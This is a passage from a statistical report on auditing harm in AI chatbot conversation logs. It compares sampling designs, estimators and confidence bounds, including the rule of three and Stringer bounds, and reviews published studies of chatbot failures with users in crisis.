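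For single-location employers, Bocci and Beaumont tried minimum sampling fractions between 0.001 and 0.006 and settled on 0.003, which keeps weights to about 333 or less. This minimum brought no appreciable gain apart from controlling the weights. In the example log, it would require reading about 30,000 unflagged conversations, six times as many as the auditor can read.

### How often to read each conversation

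Most classifiers produce a score rather than a flag, and the auditor can use the score to set the chance of reading each conversation. Making that chance proportional to predicted severity usually doesn't give the most accurate estimate.

Under Poisson sampling, the variance of the estimated total is

Σ yᵢ² (1/πᵢ − 1), summed over the whole log.

The auditor doesn't know yᵢ, but may be able to estimate the average squared score of conversations that look like conversation i to the classifier. Call this mᵢ. The aim is then to make Σ mᵢ/πᵢ as small as possible for a fixed number of readings. If the auditor raises one conversation's chance slightly and lowers another's by the same amount, the expected number of readings doesn't change. At the best allocation, such a swap can't reduce the variance, so both conversations must have the same effect on it. That effect is mᵢ/πᵢ² per unit of probability,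 so mᵢ/πᵢ² must be equal for all conversations, which gives

πᵢ proportional to √mᵢ.

The chance of reading a conversation should therefore be proportional to the square root of its expected squared score. Stratified sampling has a close equivalent called Neyman allocation, which divides the readings among strata in proportion to each stratum's size times the standard deviation of its scores.

The root matters a great deal when severe cases are rare. In the redesigned example, the expected severity of a flagged conversation is 180 and that of an unflagged one is 0.02, a ratio of 9,000. The roots of the expected squared scores are 424 and 3.2, a ratio of only 134. The two rules lead to very different samples:

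| Rule | Flagged conversations read | Unflagged conversations read | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to expected severity | 5,000 (all) | 5,000 | 447,000 |
| Neyman allocation | 573 | 9,427 | 334,000 |

So 10,000 readings give a more accurate estimate when only a random sample of the flagged conversations is read. A sample of 573 is enough to estimate the harm in the flagged group, and using the freed readings on unflagged conversations reduces the weight of the missed severe conversations from 1,999 to 1,060. Baillargeon and Rivest report similar cases, in which removing a take-all stratum reduced the necessary sample from 92 to 82 for a population of debtors and from 107 to 95 for one of US colleges.

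The auditor still has good reasons to read all 5,000 flagged conversations. The developer can act on each of the 900 severe conversations found, and 900,000 points of harm are counted instead of estimated. Neyman allocation also requires the auditor to know roughly how many severe conversations the classifier misses. An auditor who assumed it missed none would apply the same formula and read every flagged conversation.

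*A generalization of the Lavallée and Hidiroglou algorithm for stratification* addresses this problem in business surveys. In one of its models, the survey variable equals the register value for most units but differs greatly for a few, and the algorithm accounts for those few when setting the strata and sample sizes. An auditor could do the same with a miss rate from earlier audits.

A graded score helps more than a better allocation between two groups. Suppose the 95,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores contain 80 of the 100 missed severe ones. If these conversations form a third stratum, Neyman allocation assigns about 1,020 readings to the flagged group, 1,470 to the new stratum and 7,510 to the rest. The standard error falls to about 186,000. About three-quarters of the readings still go to conversations the classifier scores as harmless.

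### A minimum chance for every conversation

A classifier can give a severe conversation a score near zero. If the chance of reading it is also near zero, its weight becomes very large. If the auditor read all 5,000 flagged conversations but only 100 of the others, each unflagged conversation would have a weight of 99,950. The standard error would be about 3,200,000, three times the standard error of a simple random sample of 10,000.

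Reading no unflagged conversations would remove the sampling error but leave out 200,000 points of harm every time. The mean squared error would be lower, since a constant error of −200,000 is less than half the redesigned sample's standard error of 447,000. Business surveys sometimes leave out very small firms in this way, in what Baillargeon and Rivest call a take-none stratum. The statistician can roughly correct the estimate because the business register gives the small firms' share of a related quantity, such as turnover. The auditor has no comparable figure, because the missing severe harm is in conversations that the classifier failed to recognise. Reading some unflagged conversations contributes to the estimate and also checks the classifier. If the classifier had missed 10,000 severe conversations instead of 100, a sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would include at least one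 of them 99% of the time.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, guarantee a minimum chance by mixing the chosen rule with a uniform one:

πᵢ = (1 − τ) × (chance under the chosen rule) + τ × n/N.

Here τ lies between 0 and 1, and the auditor can tune it on past data. The default when the auditor has to choose as labels come in is τ = 0.5, which gives every conversation at least half the chance it would have in a simple random sample. In the example log, this limits weights to 2,000.

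The Pinterest system has a similar safeguard. Dobi and colleagues make the chance of sampling a post proportional to its views multiplied by (s^γ + ε), where s is the risk score, γ controls how much a higher score raises that chance, and ε is a small positive number. Posts without a score, such as very recent ones, receive a typical score so they can still be sampled. In production, using the risk score multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

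A sample with more violations doesn't always give a more accurate estimate. Dobi and colleagues simulated a population of 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violating, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% range of the estimates by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the range by another 15% or so. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a handful of posts with extreme weights dominated each estimate.

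They also simulated an outdated classifier by making its scores progressively less informative. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the range widened by 27% and then by 63%. This stable average is the main advantage of using a classifier to choose the sample instead of using its scores as the answer. However, the violations in this simulation were 50 times as common as severe conversations in the example log, so every sample contained many. An auditor whose sample contains few severe conversations might not notice the loss of precision.

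### Adding predictions to the estimate

The classifier can contribute to the estimate as well as to the choice of sample. Let fᵢ be its predicted severity for conversation i. The difference estimator adds up the predictions for the whole log and then uses the sample to correct them:

T̂_D = Σ fᵢ over the whole log + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the sample.

The second sum is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total prediction error. On average it equals that error, so T̂_D is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Its variance has the same formula as before, with yᵢ − fᵢ in place of yᵢ, so it depends on how far the predictions are from the actual scores.

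In the example log, this helps only a little. Suppose the auditor draws a simple random sample of 10,000 and predicts each group's average harm, which is 180 for flagged conversations and 0.02 for the others. The standard error falls from 1,000,000 to 915,000. The prediction of 180 is the same for every flagged conversation, and it is 820 too low for the severe ones. If the 900 severe conversations were among 1,000 flagged ones instead of 5,000, predicting 900 for each flagged conversation would reduce the standard error to about 436,000.

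Predictions also do little to improve the estimate from the redesigned sample. All flagged conversations are read, so they have no sampling error to reduce, and the predictions for severe cases that were not flagged are near zero.

The generalised regression estimator uses the same formula but fits the predictions to the sample, for instance by a weighted regression of severity on the risk score. The predictions then depend on which conversations the auditor drew, which introduces a small bias. Using this estimator also affects how many conversations the auditor should read with certainty. Pandher, at Statistics Canada, proposed an algorithm for it that divides a skewed population into units that are always included and units that are sampled.

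Flexible machine learning models can cause a more serious problem. If a model overfits the sampled scores, its errors within the sample are small and the auditor will underestimate the variance. Dagdoug and Haziza recommend cross-fitting, in which the auditor divides the log into parts at random and predicts the scores in each part with a model trained only on sampled conversations from the other parts. Under Poisson sampling, this keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. But if the sample contains only one severe conversation, the model that predicts its score was trained without any severe examples. An auditor needs a model trained on other data to predict such cases.

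Machine learning researchers presented the difference estimator in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) traces the idea to survey statisticians in 1976 and to a 1994 method for estimating causal effects.

### Active inference

Zrnic and Candès combine the difference estimator with unequal sampling. The variance now depends on the prediction errors, so it is lowest when the chance of reading a conversation is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. The auditor trains a second model on past data to predict the size of the classifier's errors, mixes the resulting chances with a uniform rule, and draws a Poisson sample. A conversation that the classifier correctly scores as almost certainly severe is therefore less likely to be read than a doubtful one, whereas sampling by predicted severity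 would favour it.

In tests on survey, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès found that active inference could match the accuracy of ordinary sampling with over 80% fewer labels. The gain depends on knowing where the predictions are unreliable. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates too noisy. Its method estimates how good the scores are and samples more uniformly when they are poor.

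*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) updates the predictor and the sampling rule after each label, so an auditor could react when the first readings reveal an unexpected kind of harm. It gives two common measures of uncertainty for a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability p: twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, and √(p(1 − p)). The choice between them matters little for common outcomes. In the redesigned example, p is 0.18 for a flagged conversation and about 0.00001 for an unflagged one. The first measure makes a flagged conversation about 18,000 times as likely to be read as an unflagged one, so the auditor would read every flagged conversation. The second makes it about 120 times as likely, which is close to Neyman allocation. The experiments in *Pro-Active Inference* use the first measure, with some uniform sampling mixed in, but an auditor looking for rare harms should use the second.

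Poisson sampling also makes the number of conversations read random, which is awkward for an auditor with a fixed budget. Skalnes and Oberst replace it with conditional Poisson sampling, an older survey method. In its simplest form, this method redraws the whole sample until it has exactly the intended size. Redrawing changes each conversation's chance of inclusion, so an algorithm first adjusts the probabilities to make the final chances match the intended ones.

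They prove that in large samples the variance is never higher than under Poisson sampling. To test this, they drew 5,000 samples at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. The table shows the change in root mean squared error for some of their real-data examples.

| Quantity estimated | Average error of the predictor | Compared with simple random sampling | Compared with Poisson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
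| Effect of age on income | −19% | −42% | no clear difference |
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging | −1% | −9% | no clear difference |
| Mean income in Alabama, with a model trained on California | +29% | −15% | −3% |
| Approval of Biden's messaging, with a distorted predictor | +35% | −11% | −16% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging, with a distorted predictor | +115% | +86% | −13% |

In the last row, the predictor put average approval at 65% when it was 30%. The estimate was still unbiased, but its error was 86% larger than with simple random sampling, because the predictions had concentrated the readings on the wrong people. When the predictor is badly biased, Skalnes and Oberst advise using simple random sampling or setting the sampling probabilities with a separate model.

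Fixing the sample size would be convenient in a harm audit but would hardly improve the estimate. The reduction in the variance of the total is

(Σ eᵢ(1 − πᵢ))² / Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), with both sums over the whole log,

where eᵢ is the prediction error, or the score itself if the auditor uses no predictions. For equal sampling chances in the example log, this is about 1.2 × 10⁸, or roughly 0.01% of the variance. The random sample size matters when every additional reading moves the estimate by a similar amount. Here nearly every reading adds nothing, and the estimate depends on whether the sample includes a severe conversation.

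The confidence intervals in this literature need caution for the same reason. Zrnic and Candès's theory for rules that change during sampling assumes that no single observation contributes a disproportionate share of the variance. Skalnes and Oberst assume that the chances of being sampled stay well above zero as the population grows. Their tests involve opinions, incomes and proteins, where a sample of a few hundred contains many informative cases. In the redesigned example, the sample has only a 5% chance of including any of the conversations that cause most of the variance.

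### Reading far more conversations

Another way to change the sample is to make it much larger by automating the labelling. Pinterest gives each sampled post and a written policy to a language model, which returns a label and a short reason. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review and can process over a million posts a day.

A simple random sample of one million conversations from the example log would contain about 100 severe ones and have a standard error of about 95,000, less than a quarter of the redesigned sample's. It also wouldn't rely on a classifier having flagged the right conversations. But the labels must be correct, since false alarms among the other 999,900 conversations could easily outnumber the 100 severe ones. The auditor could have people check every conversation the model labels severe, but the estimate would then miss any severe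 conversation the model labels harmless, unless people also read a random sample of the conversations labeled harmless.

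## Report rates and bounds by severity, not one total

An auditor can estimate how many conversations fall into each severity band instead of combining the bands into one total. Cut-offs, tail models and risk-based sampling are all meant to improve the estimate of a single total, the sum of the severity scores, but that sum depends on which scores the auditor chose. Counting the conversations in each band doesn't require scores, and the auditor can put a reliable upper limit on a count even when the sample contains no severe cases.

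### One score can decide the sum

Suppose three auditors agree on which conversations in the example log are mild and which are severe. All three score a mild conversation at 1, but the first scores a severe one at 100, the second at 1,000 and the third at 10,000.

| Score of a severe conversation | True total harm | Share from severe conversations | Standard error with 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
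| 100 | 200,000 | 50% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100,000 | 91% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,100,000 | 99% | 10,000,000 |

The totals differ by a factor of 50, although the auditors agree about every conversation. This matters because comparisons between models can also depend on the scale. Suppose a new model halves the number of severe conversations and doubles the number of mild ones. Total harm rises from 200,000 to 250,000 on the first scale and falls from 1,100,000 to 700,000 on the second. It falls whenever a severe conversation counts for more than 200 mild ones.

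Severity ratings are usually only rankings, so we can't use them to decide which side of 200 is right. Sharma and colleagues rate failing to correct a mistaken statistic as a mild distortion of a user's view of reality and confirming a delusion about a government plot as a severe one, but they don't specify how many mild cases are as bad as one severe case. The model that did the rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. That is good agreement for a ranking, but once the levels have scores, a one-level disagreement could change a case's score by a factor of ten or a thousand.

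Harms are even harder to add when they differ in kind. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice that stalking victims get from web searches, Reddit and chatbots. Some of the advice, such as changing a password, could alert the abuser. Some web pages contained links that security tools flagged as malicious, and some Reddit threads contained toxic comments. The paper reports each problem separately and doesn't combine them into an overall safety ranking. A combined score would require deciding how many insults are as harmful as a given increase in the risk of violence.

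Some harms can't be attributed to a single conversation. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that psychological harm from chatbots depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over repeated use. The same affectionate reply may be harmless to one person but add to another's growing dependence. They therefore detect eight behaviours, such as a model claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human company, and do not treat a detection as proof of harm. An auditor can count such replies, but any severity score is partly a guess about a person the auditor knows little about.

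### Counting by band

The standard interval for a count is the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the highest share of severe conversations at which a sample would still contain as few as the auditor found at least 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the lowest share at which a sample would contain as many as the auditor found at least 2.5% of the time. The calculation uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation, so the interval has at least 95% coverage however rare the severe cases are. (The binomial distribution assumes that the auditor could draw the same conversation twice, which makes almost no difference when the sample is a thousandth of the log.)

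For 10,000 readings from the example log, the intervals are:

| Severe conversations in the sample | 95% interval for the number in the log (truth: 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3,700 |
| 1 | 25 to 5,600 |
| 2 | 240 to 7,200 |
| 3 | 620 to 8,800 |
| 4 | 1,090 to 10,200 |

The interval fails only when the sample contains four or more severe conversations, so it contains the true value in 98% of samples. The usual interval around the estimated total contained the true total in 63%. The intervals for severe conversations are very wide, but one severe conversation in 10,000 is too little data for much narrower ones. The interval for mild conversations is much narrower relative to their number. With 100 in the sample, it runs from about 81,000 to 122,000.

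When the sample contains no severe case, the upper limit has a simple form. If a share p of the log is severe, the chance that n readings include none is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. An auditor who finds no severe case in 10,000 readings can say with 95% confidence that at most 3 in 10,000 conversations are severe, which allows up to about 3,000 in the log. (The table gives 3,700 because a two-sided interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.) To bring the limit down to 100 severe conversations, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 and find none.

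The rule of three also gives a usable range for the redesigned sample, in which the auditor typically finds 900 severe conversations among the 5,000 flagged ones and none among the 5,000 others. The unflagged part of the log could still contain up to about 6,000 severe conversations, so the auditor can report at least 900 and at most about 6,900, a range that contains the true number.

Reporting many bands makes it more likely that at least one limit is wrong. If an auditor publishes 95% upper limits for ten categories of harm, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 50%. Allowing each limit only a 0.5% chance of error keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. The rule of three then becomes a rule of 5.3, so finding no cases in 10,000 readings allows up to 5,300 in the log. This increase is modest, given that the auditor can then defend all ten limits together.

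### Why a bound on the total needs a ceiling

An upper limit of 3,000 on the number of severe conversations implies an upper limit of 3,000,000 on their total harm only if no conversation scores more than 1,000. Without some upper limit on severity, no method can give a useful upper limit on the total.

Suppose a method calculates an upper limit on total harm from the sampled scores, and on the example log that limit is below 20 million in 99% of samples. Now suppose one harmless conversation is changed so that it scores a billion. Only one sample in 1,000 includes that conversation. All other samples contain the same scores as before, so the method gives the same limits for them. The true total is now over a billion, but the limit is still below 20 million in at least 98.9% of samples. Only methods that usually give an enormous or infinite limit avoid this error.

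Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a general version for independent draws from an unknown distribution. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, explain that even if we consider only distributions whose moments are all finite, any interval for the mean that is certain to be finite under even one of them has a guaranteed coverage of zero. An auditor therefore needs to assume more than that severities have no heavy tail. When scores can't be negative, the problem affects only the upper limit, and *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) addresses this case. The harm already found in the sample is always a valid lower limit on the total.

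A ceiling makes a valid bound possible, but the auditor also needs a method that uses it. Romano and Wolf show that even when every value lies between 0 and 1, normal and bootstrap intervals have no guaranteed coverage above zero, because a value can be so rare that nearly every sample misses it. Their own interval has guaranteed coverage and, in very large samples, is about as short as the normal one.

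Methods with guaranteed coverage can give very high upper limits when a log is almost all zeros. Anderson's older method draws a confidence band around the whole distribution of scores and finds the highest mean that fits inside it. When a sample from the example log contains no severe conversations and the ceiling is 1,000, this method gives an upper limit of about 136 million, more than 100 times the true total.

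### How financial auditors bound a total

Accountants faced the same difficulty long before AI developers did. Most entries in a set of accounts are correct, and a sample may contain no errors. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, from the National Academies Press, describes 55 sets of customer accounts with a median error rate of 2.4%. At that rate, a typical sample of 100 entries would contain only two or three errors. Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, and Frederick Stephan, of Princeton, developed a method to give a sensible limit even when the sample contained no errors. Stringer presented it in 1963.

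The method assumes that errors are overstatements and that no error exceeds the entry's recorded value, so an invoice recorded at $500 can be wrong by at most $500. Auditors divide each error by the recorded value to get a fraction between 0 and 1, called the taint. They select entries with probability proportional to recorded value, as if drawing individual dollars. The total error is then the average taint of a dollar multiplied by the total recorded value. *Dollar-unit sampling and “taint”* points out that any valid limit on the average of numbers between 0 and 1 therefore gives a limit on the total error.

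Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, give the formula for the Stringer bound:

bound = Z × [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)t₁ + (u₂ − u₁)t₂ + …].

Z is the sum of all the ceilings, t₁ is the largest taint in the sample, t₂ is the second largest, and so on. uᵢ is the one-sided upper limit on the share of wrong entries when the sample contains i wrong entries. The first term, u₀, is the rule of three, and it allows for unseen errors as if each were as large as its ceiling. Each error in the sample raises the bound in proportion to its taint.

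In the example log, a ceiling of 1,000 on every conversation makes Z equal to 10 billion. Since all the ceilings are equal, a simple random sample already has the right selection probabilities. With 100 mild conversations in the sample, the results are:

| Severe conversations in the sample | Stringer bound on total harm (truth: 1,100,000) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,100,000 |
| 1 | 4,900,000 |
| 2 | 6,400,000 |

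The Stringer bound is above the true total every time, even when the auditor has found no severe case. But it is far above the total, which Berger and colleagues say is usual, and in accounting this can lead auditors to reject acceptable accounts. They propose a tighter bound based on empirical likelihood, which is the highest mean that a plausible reweighting of the sampled values can produce. It performs better in their simulations, but it can't exceed the largest value in the sample. For a sample from the example log with 100 mild conversations and no severe ones, it would give a limit of about 117,000. The Stringer bound is higher because it allows for severe cases that the sample missed, and a harm auditor needs that allowance.

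The ceiling now matters as much as the severe score did. If the auditor raises it from 1,000 to 10,000, the bound for the same sample with no severe conversations rises from 3.1 million to about 30 million. The method is therefore most useful where the ceiling comes from outside the audit. *Dollar-unit sampling and “taint”* lists several such cases in litigation, including healthcare fraud, where the loss can't exceed the amount billed, and unpaid overtime, where the number of days worked limits it. For injuries from toxic substances, it gives only a lower limit of zero.

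Only some harms from AI systems have a known maximum. Suppose a company's AI agents make purchases, and the spending limits on all their runs add up to $50 million. If an auditor selects 10,000 runs in proportion to their limits and finds no improper spending, total losses from it are at most about $15,000, with 95% confidence. If a few runs have most of the spending authority, the auditor can get a tighter bound by reading those first. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) combines a statistical interval with limits that hold with certainty, since the total can't exceed the errors found so far plus the full value of everything unread. The harm from a conversation with a suicidal user has no comparable ceiling. An auditor can bound the number of such conversations that went badly, but bounding their total harm would require inventing a maximum for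 each one.

### What studies of real conversations report

AI developers and outside researchers have published several estimates from real use. Of the four described here, three report shares or counts for separate kinds of conversation, and the fourth adds up conversations without weighting them. None estimates a severity-weighted total or uses the conditional-bias estimator.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a conventional audit. It covers Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers, including the lead author. They drew random samples of 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, from users who had agreed to share data for research. They counted a conversation as a failure if it showed a risk of suicide or self-harm but neither the chatbot nor a separate safety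 classifier offered crisis resources.

A language model judged every conversation four times. In September, one positive judgement was enough to flag a conversation, and 576 were flagged. That was more than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so in December the researchers required three positive judgements out of four and got 224 flags. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of these 800 conversations. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them, leaving three failures, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent.

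The researchers also gave clinicians a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations, without showing them what the automated systems had decided. The clinicians found a risk in six, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. These results support very different failure rates, depending on the denominator:

| Failures | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 conversations that the judge flagged | 0.38% |
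| 3 | 80 confirmed risks that the classifier missed | 3.75% |
| 3 | All 20,000 sampled conversations | 0.015% |
| 0 | 600 conversations in the blinded review | at most 0.50% |
| 0 | 6 confirmed risks in the blinded review | at most 39% |

Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38% and the 0.50%. The first is hard to interpret, because 264 of the 800 flagged conversations turned out to involve no risk, and the study defines its main measure as a share of confirmed risks. The 0.50% comes from the rule of three and is a sound limit on failures per conversation. It allows up to 5,000 failures in every million conversations. But a person in crisis would want to know how often the chatbot fails people in crisis, and six cases can rule out only failure rates above 39%. (The rule of three is too rough for a sample of six, so that figure comes from the exact formula.)

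The blinded review is still the best feature of the design, because it includes conversations that no automated system flagged. When Akpinar and colleagues tried their detectors on outside collections of conversations, they checked only the flagged replies, and they say this prevents them from estimating how common the behaviours are.

The three failures also show why a count should come with a description of the cases. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to agree to contact a person but gave no hotline number until two sessions later. In the third, the chatbot calmed a user who had wanted to self-harm, and the user thanked it afterwards. Any severity score for these cases would be debatable, but readers can judge the cases for themselves from three short descriptions.

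OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate estimates for three kinds of distress:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user shares add up to 0.37%, but some users show more than one sign, so the share with at least one could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%. We therefore can't calculate even an unweighted total from the published categories. OpenAI gives no sample size or interval, and warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. It also reports that undesired responses fell by 65% to 80% in real use, but it doesn't report how many remain, which matters more for estimating harm than the percentage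 reduction.

Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring harm that occurred. They rated the potential for harm, and also looked for signs that a user had acted on a false belief or regretted following the AI's advice. They found signs of acting on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and signs of regret in 0.018% (95% interval 0.016% to 0.021%). The intervals are narrow because 0.048% of 1.5 million conversations is about 720 cases. With that many cases, an exact interval would be almost the same as the approximate Wilson interval they used.

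Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had demonstrably adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. By the rule of three, cases that their method can detect from the text of a conversation occur in at most 2 per million conversations, or 200 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. But a user who has absorbed someone else's values may never say so, and the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably underestimates.

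Mengesha and colleagues come closest to giving a total. They estimate that AI systems encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They had no log to sample, so they estimated the number of US chatbot users, applied OpenAI's 0.15% rate to each week, and multiplied by the share of undesired responses. They put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

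Those last percentages are the weak point of the estimate, because Mengesha and colleagues derived them from OpenAI's tests on conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use, so 4 million could be much too high. Mengesha and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction, which may not be enough. Their figure also counts a chatbot that failed to discourage a passing thought the same as one that encouraged a suicide. Even without severity scores, the total depends heavily on the assumed failure rate.

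### Decisions still need weights

Reporting severity bands separately doesn't remove the need to compare them. Suppose the developer of the system in the example log can afford only one of two safeguards. One would prevent a fifth of the severe conversations, or 200, and the other would prevent half of the mild ones, or 50,000. If preventing harm is the only consideration, choosing the first implies that a severe conversation is at least 250 times as bad as a mild one, and choosing the second implies that it is at most 250 times as bad. Either choice applies a weight. If the audit reports only counts, the developer can leave that weight unstated, and nobody outside the company can challenge it. Publishing a total along with the scores used to calculate it makes the weight public.

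Anyone who has the counts at each severity level can calculate a total with their own weights, but nobody can recover the counts from a total. If a severe conversation has a weight of 1,000 and a mild one has a weight of 1, a total of 1,100,000 could mean 1,100 severe conversations or 1.1 million mild ones. The auditor should therefore publish the counts and their intervals first, followed by totals under several stated sets of weights chosen before drawing the sample.

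Counts miss differences in harm within the top severity band. The "severe" band has no upper limit, so a conversation that contributed to one death and one that contributed to a hundred each add one to the count. The auditor can add a higher band for the gravest cases, and can describe each severe case individually, since the sample will contain few of them. For cases outside the sample, the count gives a bound on how many there are, but not on how bad the worst one is.

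Stating the weights may not settle the choice between the safeguards either, because the auditor doesn't know the true counts. With one severe conversation in 10,000 readings, the log could contain from 25 to 5,600 severe conversations. The first safeguard, which prevents a fifth of them, would stop between 5 and 1,120. If the second still prevents 50,000 mild ones, the weight at which the two safeguards are equally good is between about 45 and 10,000. A developer who thinks a severe conversation is 20,000 times as bad as a mild one can therefore choose the first safeguard with some confidence, but one who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad has to read more conversations to decide.

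## How much accuracy is gained, and how much harm is understated

The main argument for the conditional-bias estimator is that it usually has a lower mean squared error than the unbiased estimate. However, in a log of mostly harmless conversations, it understates harm on average. The gain in accuracy and the bias are both largest when λ, the expected number of severe conversations in the sample, is small.

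### What the simulations found

In their 2013 paper, Beaumont and colleagues drew 10,000 Poisson samples from each of six artificial populations of 500 to 5,000 units. Each unit's chance of selection was proportional to a size measure known for the whole population. In three of the populations, about 2% of the values were outliers, which averaged 1,200, compared with about 100 for ordinary values. The table gives the results for those three populations, including results for another version of the estimator that sets the cut-off c by minimising an estimate of the mean squared error. Relative efficiency is in parentheses.

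| Expected sample size | Share of population | Expected outliers (λ) | Conditional-bias estimator | Cut-off chosen to minimise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 | −15.7% (55) | −23.7% (42) |
| 20 | 2% | 0.4 | −10.2% (65) | −16.1% (58) |
| 50 | 10% | 1 | −7.5% (72) | −12.3% (74) |
| 100 | 10% | 2 | −4.9% (88) | −7.2% (94) |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | −5.3% (93) | −10.0% (95) |
| 500 | 10% | 10 | −1.6% (100) | −2.3% (103) |

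The rival estimator had a smaller error only in the two smallest samples, and it understated the total by more in every row. In the populations without outliers, the conditional-bias estimator did slightly worse than the unbiased estimate. Its relative efficiency was 107 at an expected sample size of 10, and 101 or less at sizes of 50 or more.

Favre Martinoz and colleagues ran a larger test in 2015, drawing 5,000 simple random samples of each size from populations of 5,000 units. Four of these populations consisted mostly of values around 2,000, with a small share of outliers around 50,000. Another contained the online sales of French companies from a 2011 INSEE survey.

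| Population | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% outliers | −4.9% (59) | −2.9% (87) | −1.9% (96) |
| 1% outliers | −6.9% (74) | −3.5% (99) | −2.4% (102) |
| 2% outliers | −7.6% (91) | −2.9% (101) | −2.0% (102) |
| 5% outliers | −5.7% (102) | −2.2% (102) | −1.2% (100) |
| French e-commerce sales | −22.8% (47) | −14.7% (65) | −11.3% (76) |

The biases in the first four rows look mild because they are percentages of a total that comes partly from ordinary values. In the population with 0.5% outliers, the outliers supply only about 12% of the total but account for nearly all of the 4.9% shortfall, so the estimator understates their contribution by about 40%. In the example log, severe conversations supply 91% of the harm, so a similar understatement of their contribution would be plainly visible in the total.

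The French data are closer to that situation. A bias of −22.8% means that the largest company in a sample of 100 contributed, on average, almost half of the online sales being estimated. The estimator halved the mean squared error, but its estimates of sales were too low by more than a fifth on average.

### A rule for the gain and the bias

A short calculation, original to this report, explains most of these figures. Assume that all severe conversations have the same score, that they account for nearly all the harm, and that the auditor reads a small share of the log. The number of severe conversations in the sample, K, then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Each one adds an amount M to the unbiased estimate, and M is 1,000,000 in the example log. The true severe harm is λM, the unbiased estimate of it is KM, and the mean squared error of that estimate is λM².

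The conditional-bias estimator subtracts about M/2 whenever the sample contains at least one severe conversation. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−λ), so the average shortfall, as a share of the severe harm, is

(1 − e^(−λ)) / (2λ).

The effect on the mean squared error depends on how far the unbiased estimate overshoots in the samples where the correction applies. These samples exclude all those that found nothing severe, so on average their estimates are too high, by λ/(e^λ − 1) times M. Subtracting M/2 changes the average squared error in these samples by M² × (1/4 − λ/(e^λ − 1)). Weighting this change by the chance of such a sample, and comparing the result with λM², gives a relative efficiency of

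100 × (1 − e^(−λ)) × (1 + 1/(4λ)).

The last column of the table gives the 2015 simulation results for the populations with outliers. These results are from samples of 100, except at λ = 3, where the sample was 300.

| Expected severe count (λ) | Relative efficiency by the rule | Severe harm left out on average | Relative efficiency in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 48% | – |
| 0.5 | 59 | 39% | 59 |
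| 1 | 79 | 32% | 74 |
| 2 | 97 | 22% | 91 |
| 3 | 103 | 16% | 99 |
| 5 | 104 | 10% | 102 |

The rule is slightly pessimistic, mostly because the simulated outliers varied in size, with a standard deviation a fifth of their mean. Allowing for this variation changes the predictions at λ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 to about 56, 74, 93 and 103. The formula for the shortfall, multiplied by the outliers' share of each population's total, predicts biases of −4.6%, −6.7%, −7.1% and −5.7% for samples of 100, close to the simulated biases of −4.9%, −6.9%, −7.6% and −5.7%.

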